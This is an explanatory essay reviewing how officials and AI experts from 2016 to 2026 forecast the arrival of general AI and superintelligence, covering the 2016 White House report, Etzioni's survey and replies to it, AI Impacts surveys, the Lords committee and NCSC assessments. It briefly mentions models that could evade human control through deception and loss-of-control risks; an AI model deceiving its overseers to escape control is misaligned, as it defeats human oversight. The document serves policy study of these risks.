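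The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) cites the White House's October report and its 23 recommendations as background to a hearing on 30 November. Sen. Ted Cruz's office said in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* that this was the first congressional hearing solely on AI. Cruz, who chaired it, brought up Skynet, the murderous computer network in the Terminator films, and asked whether Elon Musk was right to fear that AI developers were "summoning the demon".

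The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) reports that the witnesses all agreed that there was no imminent threat given the state of the art, and that it was time to start thinking about the dangers. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, called existing systems "idiot savants" at best. The witnesses also included Eric Horvitz, whose proposal had led to AI100, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who recommended that the government help coordinate work on safety. The senators therefore heard a reassurance limited to the present together with advice to begin now, which is better guidance than "little impact". However, they heard mostly about the need for more federal money for basic research.

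*Rise of the Machines*, a House paper of September 2018, has the clearest documented link to the 2016 report. Hurd and Kelly (2018), the chairman and senior Democrat of a subcommittee on information technology, cited the report's description of narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and urged the Trump administration to build on the Obama reports. Their advice on regulation, to begin by asking whether existing rules already cover a risk, closely follows the 2016 wording.

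Hurd and Kelly then limited their examples to narrow AI and discussed jobs, privacy, bias and malicious use. That is what one would expect if they had accepted that superintelligence should have little impact on policy, but they didn't cite that sentence. For the state of general AI, they relied on testimony from Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, that systems able to work across many tasks were still underdeveloped. Etzioni had sat on the first AI100 panel, so the House was partly hearing the same expert opinion by another route.

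Other signs of the report's influence are weaker. The House Science Committee's *Hearing Charter* (2018) included the difference between narrow and general AI in the purpose of a hearing that June. IPWatchdog (2018) reported that members also wanted to know what research was under way towards general AI. Lipinski (2018), speaking for the Democrats in *Opening Statement*, thought AI was definitely the stuff of dreams, but strongly feared that it could also be the stuff of nightmares. The 2016 report had used the same distinction, but so had many other people. The hearing does at least show that some legislators were still worried.

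### When severe risk became a matter for current policy

The first directive in President Trump's February 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI told agencies to prioritize AI research in their budgets, according to the *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2019). That plan updated the companion plan of 2016, so the research agenda's passage from one administration to the next is documented. There is no comparable evidence that the forecast of "at least decades" influenced the order.

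The date when the US government first treated severe risk from advanced AI as a present concern depends on what counts as doing so. The 2016 research plan already made loss of control a subject for federally funded research. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, called for urgent action, but mainly because of competition with China and the ways hostile states might use AI.

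By September 2023 superintelligence had come up in congressional hearings and at the UN Security Council. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign-policy research institute, thought this was a distraction. It called claims that superintelligence was imminent speculative, and advised leaders to concentrate on AI's "more evolutionary problems". The White House had given similar advice in 2016, but Carnegie was outside the government and was criticizing the direction of policy.

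President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is the strongest candidate for the turning point. It required developers to notify the government when they trained models with more than a set amount of computing power, and to share the results of their safety tests. The dangers it listed included models that could help people make biological weapons and models that could evade human control through deception. Companies had to meet these reporting requirements immediately, and concerns about privacy or bias would not have led to them. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

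Biden's order did not mention the 2016 judgement or offer a new forecast. It set its threshold by computing power, so it did not need a date for general AI. The government had in effect dropped the instruction that long-term concerns should have little impact, but it had not corrected the forecast behind it, and anyone who looked up the official view could still read that general AI was "at least decades" away.

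### "At least decades" after one decade

"At least decades" means at least twenty years, and only half of that has passed, so the forecast could have failed already only if general AI exists now. The committee set a demanding standard for general AI, defining it as a system whose behaviour is at least as advanced as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks". A model that proves theorems beyond most mathematicians but fails at a task that an office junior could finish would not qualify.

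This is why people who agree about what today's models can do still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Those who think it has, or nearly has, point to the range of subjects one model can now handle and to the wave of mathematical results in 2026. Those who think it hasn't point to uneven reliability and to work that still needs human supervision. The second group has the better case under the committee's definition, since a single important gap is enough to rule out AGI, and the forecast remains unresolved.

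The report's forecast does not look strong, however. Ord's median date for transformative AI, which is at least as demanding a standard in some respects, is 2038. That implies a somewhat less than even chance that such AI will arrive before October 2036, and nobody who accepts a figure close to that can call it "very unlikely". By 2025, American officials were arguing about whether AGI was imminent, which would have made little sense if the consensus of 2016 had survived.

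If AGI arrives before the end of 2036, the main text will have been wrong, because the committee wrote that this "will not" happen. The covering letter would be slightly more accurate, because Holdren and Smith described it there as very unlikely. In the same sentence, they also predicted that machines would match and then exceed people at more and more tasks, and that prediction has held.

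## The 2016 survey that put superintelligence beyond the "foreseeable horizon"

On 20 September 2016, three weeks before the White House published its report, MIT Technology Review ran an article by Oren Etzioni, a member of the first AI100 panel, headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Etzioni had run a survey, while the White House cited none for the expert consensus it described. He was responding to Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had drawn wide attention to the dangers of superintelligent AI. Etzioni complained that Bostrom's main evidence on when human-level AI would arrive was a set of opinion surveys.

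### One question and four answers

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, people it has recognized for long records of important work in the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces the single question. It began with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including science, wisdom and social skills, and ended with "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows, or 41 percent, replied.

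| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and said the resulting 92.5 percent placed superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". A fellow who expected it in 2042 therefore counted towards the same total as one who thought it impossible. Some respondents had very distant dates in mind. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes one who wrote "Centuries most likely. But not never." But the option for later dates had no upper limit, so the figures don't show how many others expected it to take centuries.

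The question also gave respondents no way to express uncertainty. A fellow who saw a 30 percent chance of superintelligence by 2041 would still have ticked "more than 25 years", because that was the likeliest of the four answers. Etzioni would have got the same result if all 54 people who chose that answer had thought this. The 92.5 percent is a share of experts, but it is easy to misread as a probability.

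Etzioni's finding was a clear hedge with a date attached. The phrase "beyond the foreseeable horizon" removed the date and implied that nobody can usefully look 25 years ahead. Yet Etzioni was willing to look that far ahead on other subjects. That same year he predicted that in 25 years "driving will be a hobby", according to *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016).

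Press coverage did not always include the survey's time frame. Nature World News (2016) reported that most respondents did not expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future, and explained that this meant 25 years. BioEdge gave the 92 percent figure without that explanation. Its article was about "malign" superintelligence, although Etzioni had not asked whether superintelligence would be malign.

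His own article had the same problem. According to its subtitle, "few" of "the people who should really know" "believe AI is a threat to humanity", but the survey had no question about threats. Editors often write headlines, and AI Impacts lists the article under a milder one, which says that most experts see less of a threat than readers might think. The survey doesn't support that claim either.

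### Dafoe and Russell's reply

On 2 November the magazine published a response, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell. They objected that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about danger from a question about when superintelligence would arrive. Russell had taken the survey himself and answered "more than 25 years", which Etzioni then presented as evidence that experts were not worried.

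Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed little about timing. Bostrom had written that his argument did not assume the world was "on the threshold of a big breakthrough in artificial intelligence", and he thought the typical dates in his own expert surveys were, if anything, too early. Dafoe and Russell calculated that Etzioni's results were what Bostrom's would have predicted. They also noted that the same answers could have produced the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". That headline would have been a stretch too, since someone can expect superintelligence without thinking it inevitable.

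Dafoe and Russell quoted Rutherford's "moonshine" remark as a dismissal of atomic energy in general. Like the 1933 cable report, they left out his qualification that he was speaking only of the means then available.

Etzioni's reply, dated the same day, was conciliatory. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, though he thought the White House report had eased that concern. He wrote that "time will tell" on their remaining differences. He still maintained that claims about AI risk should rest on data, but he did not explain how data on arrival dates could show that experts saw no threat.

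### Dates and danger

The chance of a disaster from superintelligence by a given year is the chance that superintelligence arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that disaster follows if it does. Etzioni collected evidence only on arrival. The 20 fellows who answered "never" presumably saw no danger from superintelligence, so their replies support his headline. The other 60 replies don't show whether those fellows thought it would be dangerous.

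Researchers who asked about both timing and danger found that people can expect AI to arrive late and still think it dangerous. Dafoe and Russell reported that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. The website of PT-AI, a conference whose participants were another group in Bostrom's survey, gives 2050 as the median year by which the most-cited researchers thought human-level AI would be as likely as not. Most of them would have fitted into Etzioni's "more than 25 years" category.

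Etzioni's argument about urgency was stronger. None of the 80 fellows expected superintelligence within ten years, which was a fair answer to anyone who thought it was about to arrive. He also accepted the long-term possibility, telling Carmichael that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years. In an interview quoted in Boing Boing's *Artificial intelligence won't destroy the human race anytime soon* (2016), he complained that the qualifier "eventually" gets "lost in translation", though his own headline had no such qualifier.

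Whether 25 years is too far off to prepare for depends on how long preparation takes, which Etzioni did not discuss. Dafoe and Russell replied that by his logic people should also ignore climate change. The comparison is only partly fair. Carbon dioxide emitted today stays in the atmosphere, so each year of delay adds to the damage, whereas delaying AI safety research by a year loses a year of preparation, and Ord's argument about nearsightedness suggests that some early years are worth little. This difference affects which work should come first, but it doesn't justify ignoring a danger because it is 25 years away.

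### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace, who wrote the case study of Szilard, leads a larger series of surveys at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Dafoe worked on the 2016 round, so his reply to Etzioni and that survey are not fully independent. Grace wrote to everyone she could reach who had recently published at leading AI venues, rather than to a group of honoured fellows. She asked when it would be feasible for unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence". Some respondents got a similar question about every occupation instead.

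The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached 50 percent. The 2022 and 2023 results are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

| Survey | Replies | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which experts gave a 50 percent chance that machines could outperform people at every task moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then moved 13 years earlier in the roughly fourteen months to the 2023 survey, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The date was 45 years away in 2016, well beyond Etzioni's 25-year horizon, and 24 years away in 2023, just within it. Superintelligence would be a further step beyond such machines. The 2023 forecast also gave a 10 percent chance that machines able to outperform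 people at every task would be feasible by 2027.

These researchers were also worried. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run outcome would be extremely bad, on the scale of human extinction. The share who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from about half in 2016 to 70 percent in 2023.

Only 15 percent of the people Grace's team contacted in 2023 took part, so the sample might overrepresent worried researchers. Grace answers in *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same 5 percent. This is good evidence against a large bias, but it does not show that 5 percent is right, and Grace regards the forecasts as rough estimates. She ran a fourth survey in 2024, and in October 2025 she described its results as "coming soon".

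### How the wording changes the date

Grace's team asked half the respondents how many years it would take to reach a given probability, such as 50 percent, and the other half how likely it was within a given number of years, such as 20. If people had a settled view, the two groups' answers would match. But AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the first group's median answer for a 50 percent chance was 40 years, while people asked about the chance within 40 years gave a median of only 30 percent.

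In 2023 the gap was still large. Respondents who supplied the year gave machines a 50 percent chance of outdoing people at every task within 17 years, by 2040, while those who supplied the probability reached 50 percent after 34 years, in 2057. Etzioni's horizon ends in 2041, so an official could honestly report that experts expected this just inside the horizon or long after it, depending on which half of the sample the official quoted.

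Asking about jobs had an even bigger effect. When the 2016 team asked people about several specific occupations and then about all occupations, the median date for a 50 percent chance moved from 40 years away to 90. Yet a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the published dates depend on judgement calls about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

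These problems don't undermine the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023, because the team asked nearly identical questions each time, but the dates themselves deserve much less trust. The blog Slate Star Codex pointed out that individual researchers also disagreed enormously in 2016, with some practically certain of human-level AI by 2035 and others giving it a 20 percent chance or less by 2100.

Etzioni's appeal to people who should really know rests on the assumption that eminent researchers have better foresight, or at least a distinctive view. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported a 2016 survey of AI researchers, found that neither seniority nor citations predicted when a researcher expected AI to reach that point. Forecasts did vary by region, with a combined forecast of 30 years for respondents from Asia and 74 for those from North America.

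### Expert surveys in 2025 and 2026

The AAAI published another survey, of 475 AI researchers, in March 2025. According to Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about method and had no date, so the result is not a forecast that AGI is far away. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2030 from some new approach.

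The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel that includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). In April and May 2026, it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as an affordable commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional in the top tenth at 90 percent of the non-physical tasks. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster gave 2047.

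Those dates assume that the panel will agree that AGI exists at some point before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Multiplying the chance for each date by 80 percent gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050, so the chance reaches 50 percent some years after 2050. A minister who heard only "2050" would think AGI closer and more certain than the panel did, and might still overlook the 20 percent chance within 13 years.

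The panel's dates are later than those of Grace's 2023 respondents, even though its definition of AGI excludes physical work. Expert opinion has not moved steadily towards earlier dates, at least across surveys with different questions and respondents. But these panels have recently underestimated AI progress. The median expert forecast a best score of 33 percent on a hard coding test by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that an OpenAI model reached that score soon after the survey closed.

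*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent.

Researchers have also answered questions much closer to the one in Etzioni's headline. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, so the results still depend on which experts are asked. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic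 risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a larger survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

### The verdict so far

The majority's forecast covers 25 years, so it can't be confirmed until 2041. No fellow expected superintelligence within ten years, and it had not arrived by March 2026. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts now think it could come as soon as 2027. If it does, the majority's forecast will fail 14 years before the period ends, but these experts say only that this is possible.

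The claim that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat was about opinion in 2016, so readers can judge it without waiting until 2041. It did not hold up, because Etzioni had no evidence for it and both Bostrom's survey and Grace's were evidence against it.

In a later essay for the same magazine, Etzioni listed "canaries", or warning signs that human-level AI might be near. They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, such as puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, according to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reader's notes on the Effective Altruism Forum. Such signs are more useful than a date because they let people update their plans without agreeing on a year, provided that the signs appear early enough to leave time to act. At least one has already appeared, since language models now solve the pronoun puzzles easily.

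By 2025 Etzioni was making a different argument about AI, telling Harvard Business School in an interview: "It's not a being; it's a tool" (Etzioni, 2025). *The AI revolution* (2025) records that he also wanted AI systems to identify themselves as AI and favoured better, more unified regulation. His remark about tools has no time qualifier, so it can't be tested against a date. But Dafoe and Russell had already answered it in 2016, when they wrote that a machine can be dangerous without being malevolent or conscious if it pursues a badly chosen objective more cleverly than the people who chose it.

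## Reassurances of 2023 and 2024 that named a period

Between October 2023 and February 2024, three statements in Britain addressed how soon the worst dangers from AI might arrive. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak spoke only about the present. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said AGI was at least 12 months away, and a House of Lords committee looked three and ten years ahead. Smith and the committee gave readers dates they could check, whereas Etzioni had turned a 25-year survey answer into a "foreseeable horizon".

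### Sunak's speech and the AI Safety Institute

Sunak warned in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, that terrorists and criminals could exploit AI and that, in the most extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it completely. He quoted hundreds of AI experts who wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction as a priority, then said this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now".

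"Right now" makes this a present-tense hedge, but it is about how people should feel, so no test could have shown it to be wrong. Sunak acknowledged that some experts thought the danger would never arrive, but he said leaders still had a responsibility to act because the consequences would be so serious if it did. He had already put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI. He now announced a state AI Safety Institute, which would test new models for risks ranging from bias to the most extreme, and proposed the international panel whose work became the *International AI Safety Report*. A minister later told the Lords committee that the institute would have about £400 million to the end of the decade.

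Sunak's reassurance is evidence against the view that reassurance leads to inaction. He told the public not to worry, but he also told leaders to get to work. His government then did so much about extreme risks that, just over three months later, the Lords committee complained it was neglecting other things. Obama had given similar advice not to worry in 2016, but he gave it to his national security team, who would have had to act on the danger.

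One speech isn't enough to show that reassurance is harmless, though. Sunak had already funded the taskforce when he told people not to lose sleep, so he had made part of the decision to act before he reassured anyone. A government that is about to spend money on preventing extinction also has a reason to calm people down. And we can't learn from the speech what companies or members of parliament did if they remembered only the line about sleep.

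Some journalists mainly emphasized the warning. LBC put it in the headline, *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023), and Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, wrote that the nickname "Dr Doom" suited Sunak during parts of the speech. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* opens with the advice about sleep and reports that experts still thought speculative catastrophes were getting too much attention. The Oxford engineer Lionel Tarassenko objected in *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that extrapolation often gives results no better than random. If he was right, his objection applies to confident long-term reassurance as much as to alarm.

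Sunak did hold back on legislation, saying Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He wanted to encourage innovation, and he said nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He did not argue that the danger was too far away to need a law, so it would be unfair to blame the reassurance for the lack of one.

Three years later, on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must urgently agree that humans will always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He said self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months", as CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. If the 2023 reassurance came from the office of prime minister rather than from Sunak personally, that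 office has now replaced it with a warning, though this does not mean Sunak was wrong about October 2023.

### Brad Smith's 12 months

On 30 November 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told reporters in Britain that there was "absolutely no probability" of AGI, "where computers are more powerful than people", in the next 12 months, according to The Jakarta Post's *Microsoft president says no chance of super intelligent AI soon* (2023). He expected it to take "years, if not many decades". OpenAI, which Microsoft backs, had just dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. A source had told Reuters that an OpenAI project called Q* might be a breakthrough towards AGI, an idea Smith rejected.

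The 12-month forecast held. Nine days before it expired, the science minister Patrick Vallance told the House of Lords in *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) that the world was moving towards the potential of true AGI but "We are not there yet".

That outcome does not justify the words "absolutely no probability", since it would have been almost as likely if the chance had been 5 percent. Smith probably knew more about OpenAI's work than most people, but Microsoft had a commercial interest in reassuring people that week.

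Smith's longer forecast is much harder to prove wrong. "Years" means at least two, so it would be wrong only if AGI had arrived before December 2025. AGI had not arrived by then, at least by any definition as demanding as the White House's of 2016. The forecast rules out no later date, so the rest of it can't be tested.

Reuters gave the 12 months in its first sentence, but The Star's headline, *Microsoft president says no chance of super-intelligent AI soon* (2023), has only "soon". The headline also refers to superintelligence, a more distant technology than AGI, although both the question to Smith and his answer were about AGI.

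Smith was certain that AGI was not imminent, but he concluded that "the time to focus on safety is now". Russell had made much the same argument with his asteroid analogy.

### The Lords committee's wording

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024, after hearing 41 expert witnesses and reviewing more than 900 pages of written evidence. The committee's specialist adviser was Michael Wooldridge, who later chaired the third AI100 panel.

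The committee concluded that catastrophic risks "are not likely within three years, though this cannot be ruled out". It did not rule them out because the next generation of models might be more capable and openly available models were spreading. It used "existential risks" to mean a global threat to human life, and found it "almost certain existential risks will not manifest within three years". It was slightly less sure about the next decade, for which it wrote "highly likely not".

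The three years came from the committee's terms of reference. The inquiry was to examine what needed to happen "over the next 1–3 years", according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*, so the committee had chosen the period before it heard any witnesses. That period is sensible for planning government work, but it has no particular connection with when a catastrophe might become likely or how long it would take to prepare for one.

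Because the committee gave two periods for existential risk, a minister could judge the risk of delaying preparations, which "not imminent" does not allow. If preparing for loss of control takes seven years and the government waits out the three reassuring years before starting, it would finish in early 2034. That would be too late if the danger arrived within ten years, and the committee was noticeably less confident about that period than about the first three years.

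### Which event would count

The committee took its definition of a catastrophe from the National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious threats, but worded it in three different ways.

| Where in the committee's report | Harm to people | Financial damage | Are both needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | More than 1,000 deaths in the UK | Tens of billions | Yes |
| Start of the discussion of catastrophic risk | More than 1,000 deaths and 2,000 casualties | More than £10 billion | No ("and/or") |
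| Formal conclusion | Thousands of deaths in the UK | Tens of billions | Yes |

A cyberattack that did £12 billion of damage and killed nobody would be a catastrophe only under the middle definition. The committee also did not explain how large a part AI would have to play. Burnham told parliament in November 2026 that a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had been "enabled using AI tools", according to Digital Journal's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). If such an attack did £10 billion of damage, people would argue about whether the attackers could have done it without AI.

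The thresholds are high enough that this may not matter. According to figures the committee cited, the WannaCry attack of 2017 hit 30 percent of National Health Service trusts and cost £92 million. A £10 billion attack would cost more than 100 times as much. AI could therefore make crime and sabotage much worse without proving the three-year reassurance wrong. The committee expected something like this. It thought the most immediate dangers, which included cyberattacks, terrorism, disinformation and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, would be "minor to moderate" on the register's scale.

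Elsewhere in the same document, the committee made a forecast that is much easier to score because it specifies an event, a period and a way to measure the result. The committee thought openly available models were unlikely to outclass the best closed ones within three years "if judged on a suite of benchmarks".

### What "almost certain" meant

The committee put no percentages beside "almost certain" and "highly likely". British intelligence analysts use a published table, the probability yardstick, that ties such words to numbers. In it, "almost certain" means roughly 95 percent or more and "highly likely" means about 80 to 90 percent. By that standard, the committee's "highly likely" would leave a 10 to 20 percent chance of an existential disaster by 2034, which few people would find reassuring.

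The committee probably did not mean this. In the same paragraph it gave existential risk a "remote chance" of materialising, which on the yardstick means no more than about 5 percent. A disaster can't be more likely to happen within ten years than to happen at all, so the committee cannot have been using the yardstick for all of these phrases. It may have wanted a weaker phrase for a longer period. But a minister could not tell from the text whether the ten-year risk was one in a thousand or one in ten, and in experiments readers attach very different numbers to such words.

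The committee's summary is even less careful, because it leaves out both time limits. In it, the committee called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and wrote that they "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". The committee thus also dismissed people who worry about a 5 percent chance of disaster by 2050, though that worry is consistent with its forecasts for 2027 and 2034.

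### The evidence behind the forecasts

The committee's witnesses disagreed about existential risk. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, did not see a strong existential risk from large language models. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute thought that current abilities were "meaningfully different" from those needed to cause an existential disaster. Stuart Russell testified that language models were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". He said that they could not make and carry out long-term plans, and that he could not be certain researchers would need more than 20 years to fix such shortcomings.

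Blunsom and the Oxford researchers were talking about a type of system or its current abilities, and Russell declined to rule out the period that mattered. None of them gave a ten-year forecast. The closest substitute was a set of surveys, some of which reported a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2035. If existential disaster requires AI at least that capable, and does not always follow from it, the chance of disaster within a decade should be below 10 percent. That reasonably supports "highly likely not" if one trusts the surveys. The committee also noted that other respondents did not expect human-level AI at all.

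The committee cited oral evidence and five written submissions for its three-year judgement on catastrophes. Three submissions came from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and the others from the Royal Academy of Engineering and the government's own science department. The committee devoted several pages to the danger that large AI companies would shape policy in their own interest, and it could have applied the same suspicion to these companies' evidence, even though they know their models well.

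Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, confirmed that AI catastrophes, unlike pandemics, had no agreed warning indicators. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot". Its own forecast therefore rested on expert opinion rather than on measurements that officials could check from year to year.

### What the committee advised, and the reply

The committee told ministers to "rebalance". It thought they had become too focused on "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". It traced the change through 2023, when ministers renamed a taskforce on AI capability, gave it a safety role and disbanded the AI Council, which had promoted wider use of AI. The committee wanted more support for universities and small companies, open competition, fair treatment of copyright holders and faster work on crimes that AI was already making easier.

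The committee still wanted the AI Safety Institute to publish the technical routes by which a catastrophe might happen, with warning indicators, "as an immediate priority". It also wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models, because it thought relying on promises from a few companies would be naïve. This made its advice much more useful than the White House's in 2016, since the indicators and tests would show whether the committee's forecast was going wrong.

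The science secretary sent the government's response on 17 April (Donelan, 2024), with a single answer to 14 findings and recommendations on risk. The government said it took catastrophic risks very seriously and described a new AI risk register, which the committee had asked for. But in the section on risk it neither accepted nor disputed the forecasts for three and ten years, and it did not promise to publish warning indicators. It agreed that some compulsory rules "will ultimately be required in the future", which postponed a remedy with a word as hard to pin down as "imminent".

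The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, wrote to Donelan on 2 May that she was pleased the government agreed with the committee's assessment of "the stakes, trends and overarching approach" (Stowell, 2024). Both had agreed that AI would matter as much as the internet, but the government had not responded to the committee's forecast of when AI might become catastrophic.

### The Lords debate of November 2024

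When peers debated the report on 21 November 2024, Stowell said she thought "our overall assessment looks sound" and that AI was not going to cause societal collapse, according to Hansard, the official record. Fewer than ten of the 36 months had passed, so it was early to judge. She also said that models were getting better at working autonomously and that Britain still needed better early warning indicators, nine months after the committee had called them an immediate priority.

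The committee had written that an AI-triggered catastrophe was "not likely within three years". Lord Knight, who joined the committee after it finished the inquiry, agreed that such a catastrophe was "not an imminent risk". He was sympathetic and had read the text closely, but even he left out the three-year period. He did not use the reassurance to argue for delay, and went straight on to say that the risk needed a regulatory response.

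In his speech in the same debate (2024), Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, said that a promise about the next three years was "not very reassuring" to anyone who hoped to live longer than that. He left out the committee's forecast for the decade, which would have weakened the joke. But his objection to the short horizon was serious, and he could make it only because the committee had given a number. If it had written "not imminent", he would first have had to ask what that meant.

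Vallance, replying for the new Labour government, promised binding requirements for the handful of companies that develop the most advanced models. He described the existential threat as "hotly debated" and quoted scientists on both sides. He said officials would watch for "autonomous harm", including whether and "over what time" it would emerge, but he did not name a period himself.

### Two months before the deadline

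The committee's two three-year forecasts end in February 2027. Both look likely to hold, since no AI disaster has yet killed a thousand people in the UK or threatened human life worldwide. The ten-year forecast has more than seven years left.

In its one other prediction, the committee wrote that "we hope concerns about existential risk will decline" as people come to understand the technology better. Strasburger told the Lords he was not happy to rely on hope. In September 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded to warnings of an extinction-level event by calling on countries to "harden and build defenses", according to Ahmed's *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (2026). Two months later Sunak's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work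 on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

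## British cyber assessments with end dates

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, gives its judgements an end date and a percentage range for their likelihood. The House of Lords committee also dated its forecasts, but it did not define "highly likely". The NCSC's January 2024 assessment of AI's effect on cyberattacks covers the period to 2025, and its May 2025 assessment covers the period to 2027. Both are mainly warnings, but each includes reassurances about what AI would not yet do.

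### The probability yardstick

The percentages come from the probability yardstick, which the government sets out in full in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
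| Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% or more |

Most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so analysts use words rather than numbers to avoid seeming more precise than they are. The yardstick also makes them commit to a judgement. The guidance warns against sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like a judgement without giving one.

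The weakest term is "realistic possibility". It officially means just under an even chance, but Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that quiz participants disagreed more about its meaning than about that of any other phrase he tested.

The yardstick covers only likelihood. Analysts have a separate rating (high, moderate or low) for how sound the evidence is and how easily the judgement could change. Neither of the NCSC's assessments includes this rating, though a reader planning two years ahead in a fast-moving field would have wanted it.

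### The judgements to 2025 and 2027

The government had already used the yardstick in *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, published in October 2023, the month of Sunak's speech. The NCSC then used it in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025. The main judgements from the three papers follow.

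| Published | Judgement | Term |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Generative AI will fully automate computer hacking by 2025 | Unlikely |
| October 2023 | Threats will emerge that nobody has anticipated | Almost certain |
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over two years | Almost certain |
| January 2024 | AI will add to the global ransomware threat | Likely |
| January 2024 | Only attackers with good data, expertise and resources will manage the more sophisticated uses | Highly likely |
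| January 2024 | Attackers will achieve more advanced uses before 2025 | Unlikely |
| May 2025 | AI will make cyber threats more frequent and intense | Almost certain |
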